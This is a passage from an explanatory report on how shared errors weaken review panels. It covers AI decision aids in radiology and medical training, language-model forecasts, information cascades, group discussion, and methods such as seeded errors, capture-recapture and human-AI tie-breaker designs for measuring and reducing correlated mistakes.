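When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time, so a majority vote would probably have lowered accuracy on those mammograms. If three inexperienced radiologists voted and their errors were otherwise independent, they would choose the correct category on 89.3% of mammograms with a right suggestion and 10.2% of those with a wrong one. Voting would raise accuracy on the first group by about as much as it lowered accuracy on the second. Overall accuracy would still rise, by about 4 percentage points if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in this test, and by nearly 9 points if 5% were.

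These results show that AI can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The AI's first ten suggestions were also correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes provides a more direct comparison, because ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 cases both with and without the AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If three readers had those rates and judged independently, a majority vote would catch 79.6% of these cancers without the AI and only 33.8% with it. However, the study was small, and its test set contained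 unusually many AI errors.

Training may not be enough to protect reviewers from an aid's errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI could consult a language model about six written cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Since all the physicians had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

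The source of the advice may matter less than whether everyone receives it. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. A panel that consulted the same senior colleague before voting could therefore have the same problem as one that shared an automated aid.

People don't always follow an aid too readily. In the Strasbourg study, second readers overturned wrong AI opinions more often than wrong human ones. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with access and 74% for those without, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians benefited so little, but they evidently didn't simply copy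 the model's answers. Reviewers who behaved this way would share fewer of an aid's mistakes but would also lose much of its potential benefit.

A shared aid can also fail for a long time without its users noticing. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily judge the overall error rate. Asking several clinicians for their opinion would not help catch a missed case if they all relied on the model to flag it.

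### An aid that made groups more accurate

The strongest evidence that a shared aid need not make reviewers' errors more alike comes from a teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 336 medical trainees to four groups of 84. All of them attended a lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then judged whether nodules on 30 chest scans were benign or malignant. One group had AI assistance only in the workshop, one only while judging the scans, one both times, and one not at all.

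The AI outlined the nodule, estimated the probability that it was malignant, and listed features such as its size and composition. With 50% as the cutoff, the AI alone classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. The researchers warned the trainees that it could be wrong. Surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and the benign ones had gone three years without significant change, so the correct answers didn't depend on experts who might have shared the trainees' mistakes.

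The trainees worked separately. He and colleagues then combined the trainees' answers in every possible group of three within each condition and took the majority answer on each scan. They calculated the independence benchmark from each member's overall accuracy. The last two columns show mistakes by the groups of three, not by individuals.

| AI assistance | One trainee | Majority of three | Independence benchmark | Dependence penalty (points) | Cancers missed | Benign scans flagged |
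|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 | 17.5% | 41.5% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| While judging only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 | 21.6% | 13.2% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 | 9.1% | 13.2% |

Without AI, voting improved accuracy by 2.7 points, about a third of the 7.8 points that independent errors would have allowed. When trainees had the AI while judging, voting improved accuracy by 7.1 points, about three quarters of the possible 9.4. The aid therefore made individuals more accurate and increased the benefit of combining their judgments.

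One likely explanation is that the unaided trainees already shared many errors. Their groups flagged 41.5% of benign scans as malignant, which suggests that most trainees misread the same benign nodules. The AI could correct those errors when it was right. A shared aid adds a common cause of error, but it can also weaken an existing one, and in this experiment it seems to have weakened shared errors more than it added to them.

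The trainees also resisted the AI when it was wrong. On the five scans it misclassified, 66.7% of judgments went against it in the group that had AI only while judging, and 65.5% in the group that had it both times. Those judgments were correct, because there were only two possible answers. Both figures are above one half, unlike those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. If the trainees' errors had been linked only by whether the AI was right or wrong, a majority of three in the first of these groups would have been about 84.7% accurate, close to the benchmark of 84.9%. Most of the remaining 2.3-point penalty must therefore have had other causes, such as some scans being harder than others.

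He and colleagues don't report how the groups of three did on those five scans, or how often trainees without AI got them right. If unaided trainees were right on 90% of these judgments, the AI misled many people despite the resistance, but if they were right on 60%, it may have misled nobody. Nearly everyone could also have followed the AI on one or two of the scans, which an average over all five wouldn't show.

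When trainees had AI only while judging, their groups missed 21.6% of cancers, compared with 17.5% without it. Their overall accuracy improved only because they raised fewer false alarms. They were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 83.3% of the scans. This use of the AI might not benefit a hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm, or one whose mix of cases differs from the test's, where half of the nodules were malignant. Groups that had the AI both times missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms.

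### AI used only in training

AI in the workshop raised trainees' later unaided accuracy from 67.8% to 71.0%, but also raised the dependence penalty from 5.1 to 6.4 points. He and colleagues conclude that learning from the same AI made the trainees' errors more alike. A plausible reason is that the trainees learned the same rule for telling malignant nodules from benign ones, and so made the same mistakes where the rule didn't work.

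Their other measure gives less support to that conclusion. The *common error index* is the average number of other people in the same condition who also misjudged a scan that a trainee got wrong. It fell from 47.1 without AI to 41.3 with AI in the workshop. Each trainee was compared with 83 others, so when an unaided trainee misjudged a scan, about 57% of the others did too, although the overall error rate was 32%. With AI in the workshop, the figures were 50% and 29%. The gap was slightly smaller, so by this measure errors were no more alike with AI than without it.

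The index tends to fall whenever people make fewer mistakes, so it is a poor measure of dependence by itself. But accuracy also affects the dependence penalty. More accurate trainees would gain more from independence, so the same error correlation would have given them a slightly larger penalty. The rise in the penalty is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that AI in training leads people to make the same mistakes.

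A second experiment, with 240 other novices, tested whether the benefits of AI last after it is withdrawn. One group had AI for the first 15 scans and then judged the other 15 without it. On those, individuals were right 87.7% of the time and majorities of three 93.2%, compared with 77.8% and 82.1% for people who had never had AI. The dependence penalty was 2.6 points instead of 5.2. Another group saw a simpler form of AI in the workshop only. Its members were right 82.4% of the time, but their penalty was 5.8 points, again slightly higher than without AI.

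Experienced professionals may respond differently. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find polyps. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the decline, but if the doctors lost skill, they would be less able to make up for the AI's failures.

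All of He and colleagues' participants were novices, who had more to learn from an AI than specialists would and perhaps less confidence in overruling it. The experiments used only 30 scans. The researchers re-sorted the participants 5,000 times into groups of three and found that the differences in penalty were statistically significant, but this doesn't show whether the same differences would appear on other scans. The AI made only five errors, and a different five could change the result considerably. The researchers also formed the groups only in their analysis, as in the earlier pooling studies.

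### Lists of possibilities for general practitioners

An aid may create fewer shared errors if it offers several possibilities instead of one answer. Blanchard and colleagues simulated groups of general practitioners, some of whom had used software that listed possible diagnoses for a patient's age, sex and main complaint. One set of data came from 260 doctors who diagnosed nine written cases. The other came from 30 doctors who each saw twelve actors playing patients, six with the software and six without.

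The group's answer was the most common diagnosis among its members. In both datasets, groups were most accurate when their members had seen the list early, before gathering more information about the patient. Individual accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on the written cases and from 48% to 57% with the actors. Pooling added to these gains, and the advantage of having the early list over having no list grew with group size. If the list had mainly led doctors to the same wrong diagnoses, that advantage would probably have shrunk.

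The results for individual cases suggest why pooling and the software worked well together. Without the software, pooling reduced accuracy for five of the twelve actor patients, presumably because the most common diagnosis was wrong. With the early list, pooling reduced accuracy for only two. The software seems to have led enough doctors to consider the correct diagnosis to make it the most common answer. A list that left out the correct diagnosis could have the opposite effect.

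Some doctors saw the software's list only after entering a preliminary diagnosis, which might be expected to preserve more of their independence. Groups of these doctors still beat groups without the software, but their advantage did not grow with group size. Showing an aid's output only after reviewers have committed to an answer may reduce its influence when it is right as well as when it is wrong.

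The software also substituted for extra doctors. On the written cases, one doctor with the early list was about as accurate as a group of three without it. With the actors, one doctor with the list was more accurate than unaided groups of any size tested, up to nine. Consulting nine doctors about one patient is rarely practical, so a shared aid may be the better choice even if it makes some errors more common.

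### Forecasters and language models

AI models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of reviewers, three averaged forecasts with that correlation are worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

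That calculation probably overstates how far the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have an error correlation of 1, even if neither held a mistaken belief. For the same reason, the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters may not be comparable with the models'. But all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that shared bias.

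Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the study compared the Metaculus community's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast a few months later. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but those answers also contained information about the true outcomes. After allowing for the community's movement towards the truth, the study found no statistically significant influence from the models.

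This null result is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated, and it used models newer than any that forecasters could have consulted in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than any of the models, so they had little reason to defer to one. Even if a minority had copied a model, the site's forecast would hardly have moved, because it is a weighted median. People with less expertise might rely on a model more.

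Spiro also compared the average biases of humans and AI models across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which Spiro interprets as the models having learned human biases from their training data. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. With five subject areas and only 60 later questions, neither figure is very reliable. But if Spiro's interpretation is right, replacing a person with a model may not add a new perspective, because the model may have learned the same biases.

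### When AI takes a reviewer's place

An AI can also replace a reviewer instead of advising one. In academic peer review, an editor might ask for an AI report in place of a third referee, or two referees might each paste the paper into the same language model and submit its verdict as their own. The table shows how often a majority of three would be right if each human is right 80% of the time, the human and AI errors are independent, and the model always gives the same verdict on the same paper.

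| Reviewers | If the AI is right 80% of the time | If the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Two humans and one AI | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| One human and two copies of the AI's verdict | 80.0% | 90.0% |

Replacing one referee with an AI does no harm if the AI is equally accurate, and helps if it is more accurate. But if two of the three referees submit the AI's verdict, the AI decides every case, however the third referee votes. The editor may not notice, because the two reports can give the same opinion in different words. Judging by Li and Hai's results, asking the same model again would not help much.

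The effects extend beyond a single journal, because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere. If three journals each independently accept 80% of sound papers, only 0.8% of sound papers would be rejected by all three. If the journals all rely on the same model's verdict, 20% would be. But the shared model would also keep out more bad work. A flawed paper with a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal has a 49% chance of getting into at least one of three independent journals, but only a 20% chance if they all use the same model.

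Evidence from practice is more encouraging than these calculations for copied verdicts. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard double reading. AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Doctors later diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Interval cancers matter here because they include those that both the AI and the human readers missed. In this programme, with this AI system, less human reading did not lead to more of them.

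Peer review differs from screening because authors can use the same model before they submit. Suppose a model and a human referee each find 80% of the errors in a paper, independently. If the authors correct everything the model finds, it will find almost none of the remaining errors, while the referee will still find 80% of them.

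## Should reviewers be kept apart, or does discussion help?

Keeping reviewers apart stops them from copying each other's mistakes, but it also stops them from correcting each other. Experiments support both sides, although most tested volunteers guessing at facts rather than professionals reviewing work. It seems safest for reviewers to reach their own answers first and discuss them afterwards.

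### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, each alone at a computer, and earned money for accurate answers. They answered every question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

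When students could see other estimates, their answers converged and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate improved only slightly, if at all. The truth also tended to fall nearer the edge of the group's range of answers. Anyone consulting such a group would see twelve confident people in close agreement and have little reason to suspect an error.

Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that helps to interpret this result:

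group's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the individual estimates from the group's mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their mean is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors average about 967, and the diversity is about 867. If all three people then adopt 110, the average individual error falls to 100 and the diversity to zero, but the group's estimate is no better than before.

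The identity implies that the Zurich students became more accurate as individuals, because diversity fell sharply while the group's error hardly changed. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain in an online game. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median player's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after players first saw each other's answers, and to 9.8 after another round. So seeing other people's estimates can help someone who has to act alone, even if it doesn't help an organisation that would average the estimates anyway.

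### When people answer in turn

Influence can do more damage when people announce their answers one after another. Suppose several reviewers say in turn whether a document is sound or flawed. Both are equally likely at the start, and each reviewer has private evidence that is correct 80% of the time. If a reviewer's evidence exactly balances the earlier verdicts, the reviewer goes with their own evidence.

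The document is flawed, but the first two reviewers happen to have misleading evidence, and both call it sound. The third reviewer's evidence suggests a flaw, but the two earlier verdicts outweigh it, as the other jurors' votes did in the strategic voting example. To this reviewer, the odds are 4 to 1 that the document is sound, so the reviewer rationally ignores their own evidence and calls it sound too.

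The fourth reviewer can work out that the third would have said "sound" whatever their evidence, so the third verdict adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also says "sound", as does everyone after that, even if all of them have evidence of a flaw. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, trace the idea to work by Bikhchandani and colleagues in 1992.

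When reviewers answer in turn and can see the earlier answers, the group can lose accuracy even though each reviewer is careful. The third reviewer is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for someone working alone. But a majority of thirteen such reviewers is right only 94.1% of the time, compared with 99.3% if they answer separately, because most of the later reviewers' evidence never reaches the group. A second checker who sees the first checker's answer is in a two-person version of this sequence.

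Frey and van de Rijt tested the effect in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2021). In eight laboratory sessions, participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two shapes was larger or which of two paintings was a van Gogh. Some answered without knowing what others had chosen. Others answered in turn and could see how many people had already chosen each answer.

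On the 25 questions that most people got right by themselves, the majority was right in 179 of 200 cases when people answered separately and in 160 of 200 when they answered in turn. Influence nearly doubled the number of wrong majorities, from 21 to 40, even though it made individuals more accurate on average. Answering separately produced more correct majorities in seven of the eight sessions and the same number in the other.

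The pattern may reverse on questions that most people get wrong. On the five such questions in the laboratory experiment, Frey and van de Rijt report correct majorities in 57.5% of cases with influence and 35.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The online groups of 100 people provide stronger evidence, with figures of 30% and 9%. When a large group votes separately on such a question, the majority is almost always wrong, but with influence, a few correct early answers can sometimes lead later voters to answer correctly too. Across all 30 laboratory questions, separate answers still did better, with 193 correct majorities out of 240, compared with 183 with influence.

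Longer sequences don't necessarily fix early mistakes. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, a summary from the European University Institute, reports that the online groups eventually corrected early errors on easy questions, but on difficult ones a mistaken early majority persisted even after 100 people had answered.

### Networks without a dominant member

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that influence could also improve a group's estimate. Participants recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each answered alone, then revised the answer twice. In thirteen networks of 40 people, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours before each revision.

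The error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, or about 11%, with declines in twelve of the thirteen networks. The average individual's error fell by 23%. In eight control groups, where people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the error of the group's mean fell only from 0.69 to 0.68.

If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours' average, the group's mean would not have changed. It improved because less accurate people tended to revise their answers more than accurate people who were equally far from their neighbours' average. The more accurate people therefore had more influence on the result.

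Becker and colleagues also tested thirteen star-shaped networks, in which 39 people could see only one central person's answer. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 standard deviations when the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another, so choosing a better central person would have been nearly impossible. Choosing well might be easier in professional review, where some people are better than others.

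### Averaging the conclusions of small groups

People in these networks saw only numbers, whereas participants in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) could talk to each other. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight again individually.

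Averaging the conclusions of four groups gave an estimate with 49.2% less error than averaging the initial answers of 1,400 people. A large crowd's average still contains the error its members share. If most people think a tower is shorter than it is, asking another thousand of them won't correct the average. The groups' conclusions were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, so discussion seems to have removed some of the shared error.

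A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement, because on the four questions the groups did not discuss, averaging people's second answers reduced error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also tried seven simple rules for combining each group's initial answers, including taking the median and giving confident members more weight. None of these rules produced answers as accurate as the groups' own conclusions.

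In a second experiment, 100 people in a laboratory rated how much various methods had contributed to their agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10 on average, while averaging their estimates scored about 4. People may misremember how they reached agreement, but the ratings are consistent with the failure of the simple rules.

The result is less encouraging for an organisation with a single panel. One group of five reached a conclusion no more accurate than the average of five separate answers, and two groups did no better than ten separate people. Discussion improved accuracy only when there were three or more groups. It made answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so one group's conclusion could still be far from the correct answer.

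Drawing the final individual answers from different groups gave 26% less error on average than drawing the same number from people who had talked to each other. Five final answers from five different groups even beat the average of everyone's initial answers, because those five people had benefited from discussion but had not influenced one another.

### When following a leader pays

Influence can make a majority vote more accurate if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. In 1994, the philosopher David Estlund argued that deferring to an opinion leader doesn't automatically make voters' errors dependent, and that under certain conditions it can raise both individual and group accuracy. For example, if three junior reviewers each consulted a different senior colleague, all three would be influenced, but their errors could still be independent.

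The calculation is less favourable when everyone follows the same person. In the model that Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, analyses, each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. If the voter alone is right with probability *p* and the leader with probability *p̂*, the voter's accuracy becomes

p + π(p̂ − p).

A better leader therefore makes each reviewer more accurate but, like a shared automated aid, also leads them to make some of the same errors. The table shows how often a majority is right when each reviewer is right 70% of the time working alone and copies a non-voting leader in 40% of cases.

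| Reviewers | No leader | Leader right 90% of the time | Leader right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 92.4% | 78.0% |
| Very large group | 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |

A leader who is much more accurate than the reviewers helps small panels considerably. The advantage is gone once the panel has thirteen reviewers, and a very large group is only as accurate as its leader. A leader who is no better than the reviewers always makes the vote less accurate, because the reviewers share the leader's errors without becoming more accurate individually. Most review panels are small, so deferring to a real expert may suit them, but they need good evidence that the expert is better than they are.

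A large group can outvote a mistaken leader if reviewers copy the leader only occasionally. When the leader is wrong, a reviewer who copies with probability π and is otherwise right 70% of the time votes correctly with probability (1 − π) × 70%. This exceeds one half only if π is below about 29%. Karge's more general condition gives the same limit here. If the leader and the reviewers are equally accurate, the correlation between two reviewers' errors is π², which is only about 0.08 at that limit.

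Braha and de Aguiar model voters who copy both a set of leaders and one another. The voters have no evidence of their own, and the leaders never change their minds. If three leaders back the right answer and two the wrong one, and each voter repeatedly copies a randomly chosen leader or fellow voter, then by their formulas each voter ends up right 60% of the time, the same as if they had copied only leaders. But a majority of eleven voters is right 66.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% if they had copied only leaders. In a very large electorate, the majority is right 68.8% of the time, compared with almost 100% if voters had copied only leaders.

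In Braha and de Aguiar's model, voters copy each other and lose independence without becoming more accurate, so the majority can only become less accurate. In their simulations, majority accuracy was lower in networks with a few very well-connected voters, because many others copied them. Accuracy was higher when people consulted only their close neighbours, which kept errors more local. The model deliberately leaves out reasons and evidence, so it doesn't show what happens when people discuss a case.

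### Why the findings differ

Studies disagree about the effect of influence on both numerical estimates and yes-or-no verdicts, so the type of judgment alone doesn't explain their conflicting results. Becker and colleagues found influence safe for estimates, but Lorenz and colleagues found little benefit. Frey and van de Rijt found that influence harmed verdicts, while *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, a simulation study, found that it improved them.

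For verdicts, it seems more important that reviewers vote before they learn how others voted. If nine reviewers vote separately and split six to three, showing them the result may persuade some of the minority to join the majority, but that doesn't change the decision. If the same nine vote in turn, the first two can decide the outcome by influencing the other seven.

When people estimate numbers, the effect of seeing others' answers depends on their initial estimates. Lorenz and colleagues' students typically guessed about 170 murders, but a few very high guesses raised the mean to 838. The true number was 198, so seeing a high average pulled most people toward the truth. If the true number had been 90, the same information would have pulled most of them away from it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*,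 reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that network structure alone can't predict the effect of influence.

The distribution of influence still matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. In the star networks, for example, the whole group's result depended on one person's guess. A review meeting could work the same way if a senior member speaks first and everyone else responds to that opinion.

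Discussion can help when reviewers exchange reasons, not just answers. Frey and van de Rijt mention studies of problems that a whole group can solve if one member finds the solution and explains it. Many errors in documents are like this. For example, a reviewer who spots a wrong decimal point can show it to the others. Suppose five independent reviewers each have a 40% chance of spotting such an error. A majority vote would catch it only 31.7% of the time, but at least one reviewer would spot it 92.2% of the time. If that person could always convince the others, discussion would nearly triple the number of errors caught.

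Discussion might help less with a faint shadow on a mammogram, which is harder to settle by argument. Braha and de Aguiar describe a model by Dietrich and Spiekermann in which discussion can improve people's accuracy but can also reduce it, especially if they count widely shared evidence more than once. For example, if three reviewers cite the same laboratory result, the group may treat it as three separate pieces of evidence.

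### Recording judgments before discussion

Asking reviewers to write down their judgments before the discussion keeps much of the benefit of both approaches. They can't copy answers they haven't seen, and they can still correct one another afterwards.

Frey and van de Rijt give the most direct reason to think it matters whether people answer before or after seeing others' answers. In earlier experiments they cite, groups became more accurate when people voted independently and then revised their votes after seeing everyone else's. In their own experiment, people could see earlier answers before giving their own, and majorities became less accurate.

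Becker and colleagues and Navajas and colleagues also collected private answers first, and both found that revised answers were better. Lorenz and colleagues collected private answers first too, but their groups hardly improved, so this step doesn't guarantee that discussion will help. None of these three experiments included groups that went straight into discussion, so we can't tell from them how much of the benefit came from writing the answers down first.

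Reviewers can also revise their answers privately. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes a procedure in which people answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and receive a summary of the previous round's answers or arguments. It cites a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which both kinds of feedback improved accuracy compared with no feedback. Anonymity may reduce the pressure to agree with a senior colleague. Having reviewers write down their first answers can't reduce that pressure once the discussion starts and everyone knows who wrote what.

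## How should a review process be designed and tested?

If reviewers write down their answers before discussing them, the organisation also gets a record of who caught what. It needs that record to measure shared errors, and should do so before redesigning the process, because individual scores don't show how often reviewers are wrong about the same cases.

### Planting errors with known answers

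The most direct test uses *seeded errors*, which are mistakes that the organisation plants in ordinary work. Because the organisation knows where they are, it can fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table, including the errors that both reviewers missed. It can make the same table for false alarms using cases that it knows are sound.

The seeds have to go in before the first check, so that the second checker sees only the ones that the first let through.

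A useful test needs many planted errors. Suppose an organisation plants 200, each of two reviewers misses 20% of them, and both miss the same eight (4%). Independent reviewers would be expected to share that many misses, but eight is so few that the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At 8%, the correlation between their errors would be 0.25. If the reviewers had no shared misses among 300 planted errors, their joint miss rate would probably be below 1%.

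The seeded errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. In the earlier mammogram example, a test made up of obvious cancers would have suggested a joint miss rate of 1% when the real rate was 8%. Errors discovered after a past review missed them are more realistic, but they are probably harder to find than average for that reason. Using both kinds and reporting the results separately is safer.

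Reviewers may also become more alert if they often notice seeded errors, so the organisation should plant only a few at a time. It should remove them before the work goes out. The results can also serve as the individual feedback that reduced loafing in the monitoring experiments.

### Reviewing a sample again

Another method is to take a random sample of finished cases, including those that everyone passed, and have other people review them blind. The errors in the sample are real, so they are as hard to catch as the errors reviewers normally face. But shared errors are rare among finished cases, so finding even a few takes a lot of rereading. If one passed document in 500 contains an error, rereading 1,000 documents would turn up about two, assuming the new reviewers caught them.

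The organisation also needs a way to establish the correct answers, such as a biopsy, a later outcome or a much more thorough examination, because disagreement between reviewers gives only a minimum for their error rate. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. It could be much higher, because they can also agree on a wrong answer.

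For example, two reviewers might each be wrong on 10% of cases, with independent errors. They would disagree on 18% of cases and both be wrong on 1%. If each were instead wrong on 15.2% of cases, with an error correlation of 0.3, they would still disagree on 18%, but both would be wrong on 6.2%, about six times as many.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

*Capture-recapture* estimates how many errors remain without planting any or knowing the right answers in advance. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. For reviewers, the "catches" are the errors that each one finds, after somebody has confirmed that they are real:

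estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found.

If reviewers A and B are independent, B should find the same share of the errors A finds as of all errors. Suppose they separately read a contract that contains 100 errors, although nobody knows this. Each finds 80, and 64 of those are the same. The estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Together they have found 96 errors, so the estimate correctly implies that four remain.

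Now suppose that 20 of the errors are hard, and each reviewer finds 40% of those and 90% of the other 80. Each reviewer still finds 80 errors, but the reviewers now have 68 in common.

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who find the same errors hard |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 64 | 68 |
| Found by at least one | 96 | 92 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 94.1 |
| Estimated to remain | 4 | 2.1 |
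| Actually remaining | 4 | 8 |

The pair that left twice as many errors has an estimate of remaining errors about half as large. Both reviewers find most of the plain errors, so their lists overlap a lot, and the formula gives a lower estimate when the overlap is larger. Copying also increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Reviewers with different specialities would overlap less than independent ones, so the formula would overestimate what remains.

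A third reviewer can help reveal the problem. If this reviewer has the same strengths and weaknesses, they will also find 80 errors, and the organisation can check how many of those the first two missed. Each will have missed 12. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.8 of the same errors, but because the same errors are hard for both, they miss 3.6. One contract contains too few errors to distinguish these two figures, so the organisation would have to combine results from many contracts. The comparison still understates the problem, because the third reviewer also finds mostly plain errors. Unless the reviewers have different specialities, the capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum.

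### Choosing the next reviewer

An organisation can use these measurements to compare candidates for a second check. The table applies the earlier two-layer formula to a case in which the first reviewer misses 20% of errors.

| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the first | 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| More accurate | 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% |
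| Equally accurate but more different | 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| Less accurate but independent | 28% | 0 | 5.6% |

Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 helps as much in this example as halving the second reviewer's miss rate. The last candidate has the worst individual record but would catch more of the first reviewer's misses than the candidate who is similar to that reviewer. The organisation should make the same comparison for false alarms, which accumulate faster when the layers are more independent.

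In a majority vote, a third reviewer matters only when the first two disagree. The accuracy of the vote is therefore

p + d × (a − ½),

where *p* is the average accuracy of the first two reviewers, *d* is how often they disagree, and *a* is how often the third is right on the cases they disagree about. Suppose the first two are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3. They disagree on 22.4% of cases. If the third reviewer is right on 80% of those, the vote is right 86.7% of the time. If the third is right on only half of them, it is right 80% of the time, no better than one reviewer. Disputed cases may be harder than average, so candidates for this role need testing on disputed cases, not on a random sample.

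### A human, an AI and a tie-breaker

The third reviewer's accuracy on disputed cases is important in the hybrid confirmation tree, a design described in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). A human and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the third reviewer, a human who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

Like arbitration by a blind third reader, this design gives the same answers as a majority vote among all three. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the first two disagree on 32% of cases. The second human then reads 320 of every 1,000 cases instead of all of them, and accuracy is 89.6% either way. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the design with a majority vote of three humans in an earlier analysis of six datasets. The design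 needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate.

The later paper compares the design with the more common practice of showing a person the AI's answer and letting them decide. It uses ten existing datasets:

- two on skin cancer
- two on growths found during colonoscopy, one with expert doctors and one with less experienced ones
- two on whether reviews of beers or books were positive
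- one each on fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, false news headlines and criminal rearrest

For each case, Berger and colleagues combined the AI's answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without the AI's advice. They then compared the combined answers with those of people who had seen that advice.

The tie-breaker design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in four datasets the margin of error included zero. More than half of the cases came from the rearrest dataset, where the gain was 5.8 points. The simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points.

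The design also took more labour than giving advice to one person. In the paper's main results, the second human had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, although a supplementary table gives 20% for the expert colonoscopy doctors. The study doesn't show whether an organisation would do better to spend that extra time on a second person with AI advice.

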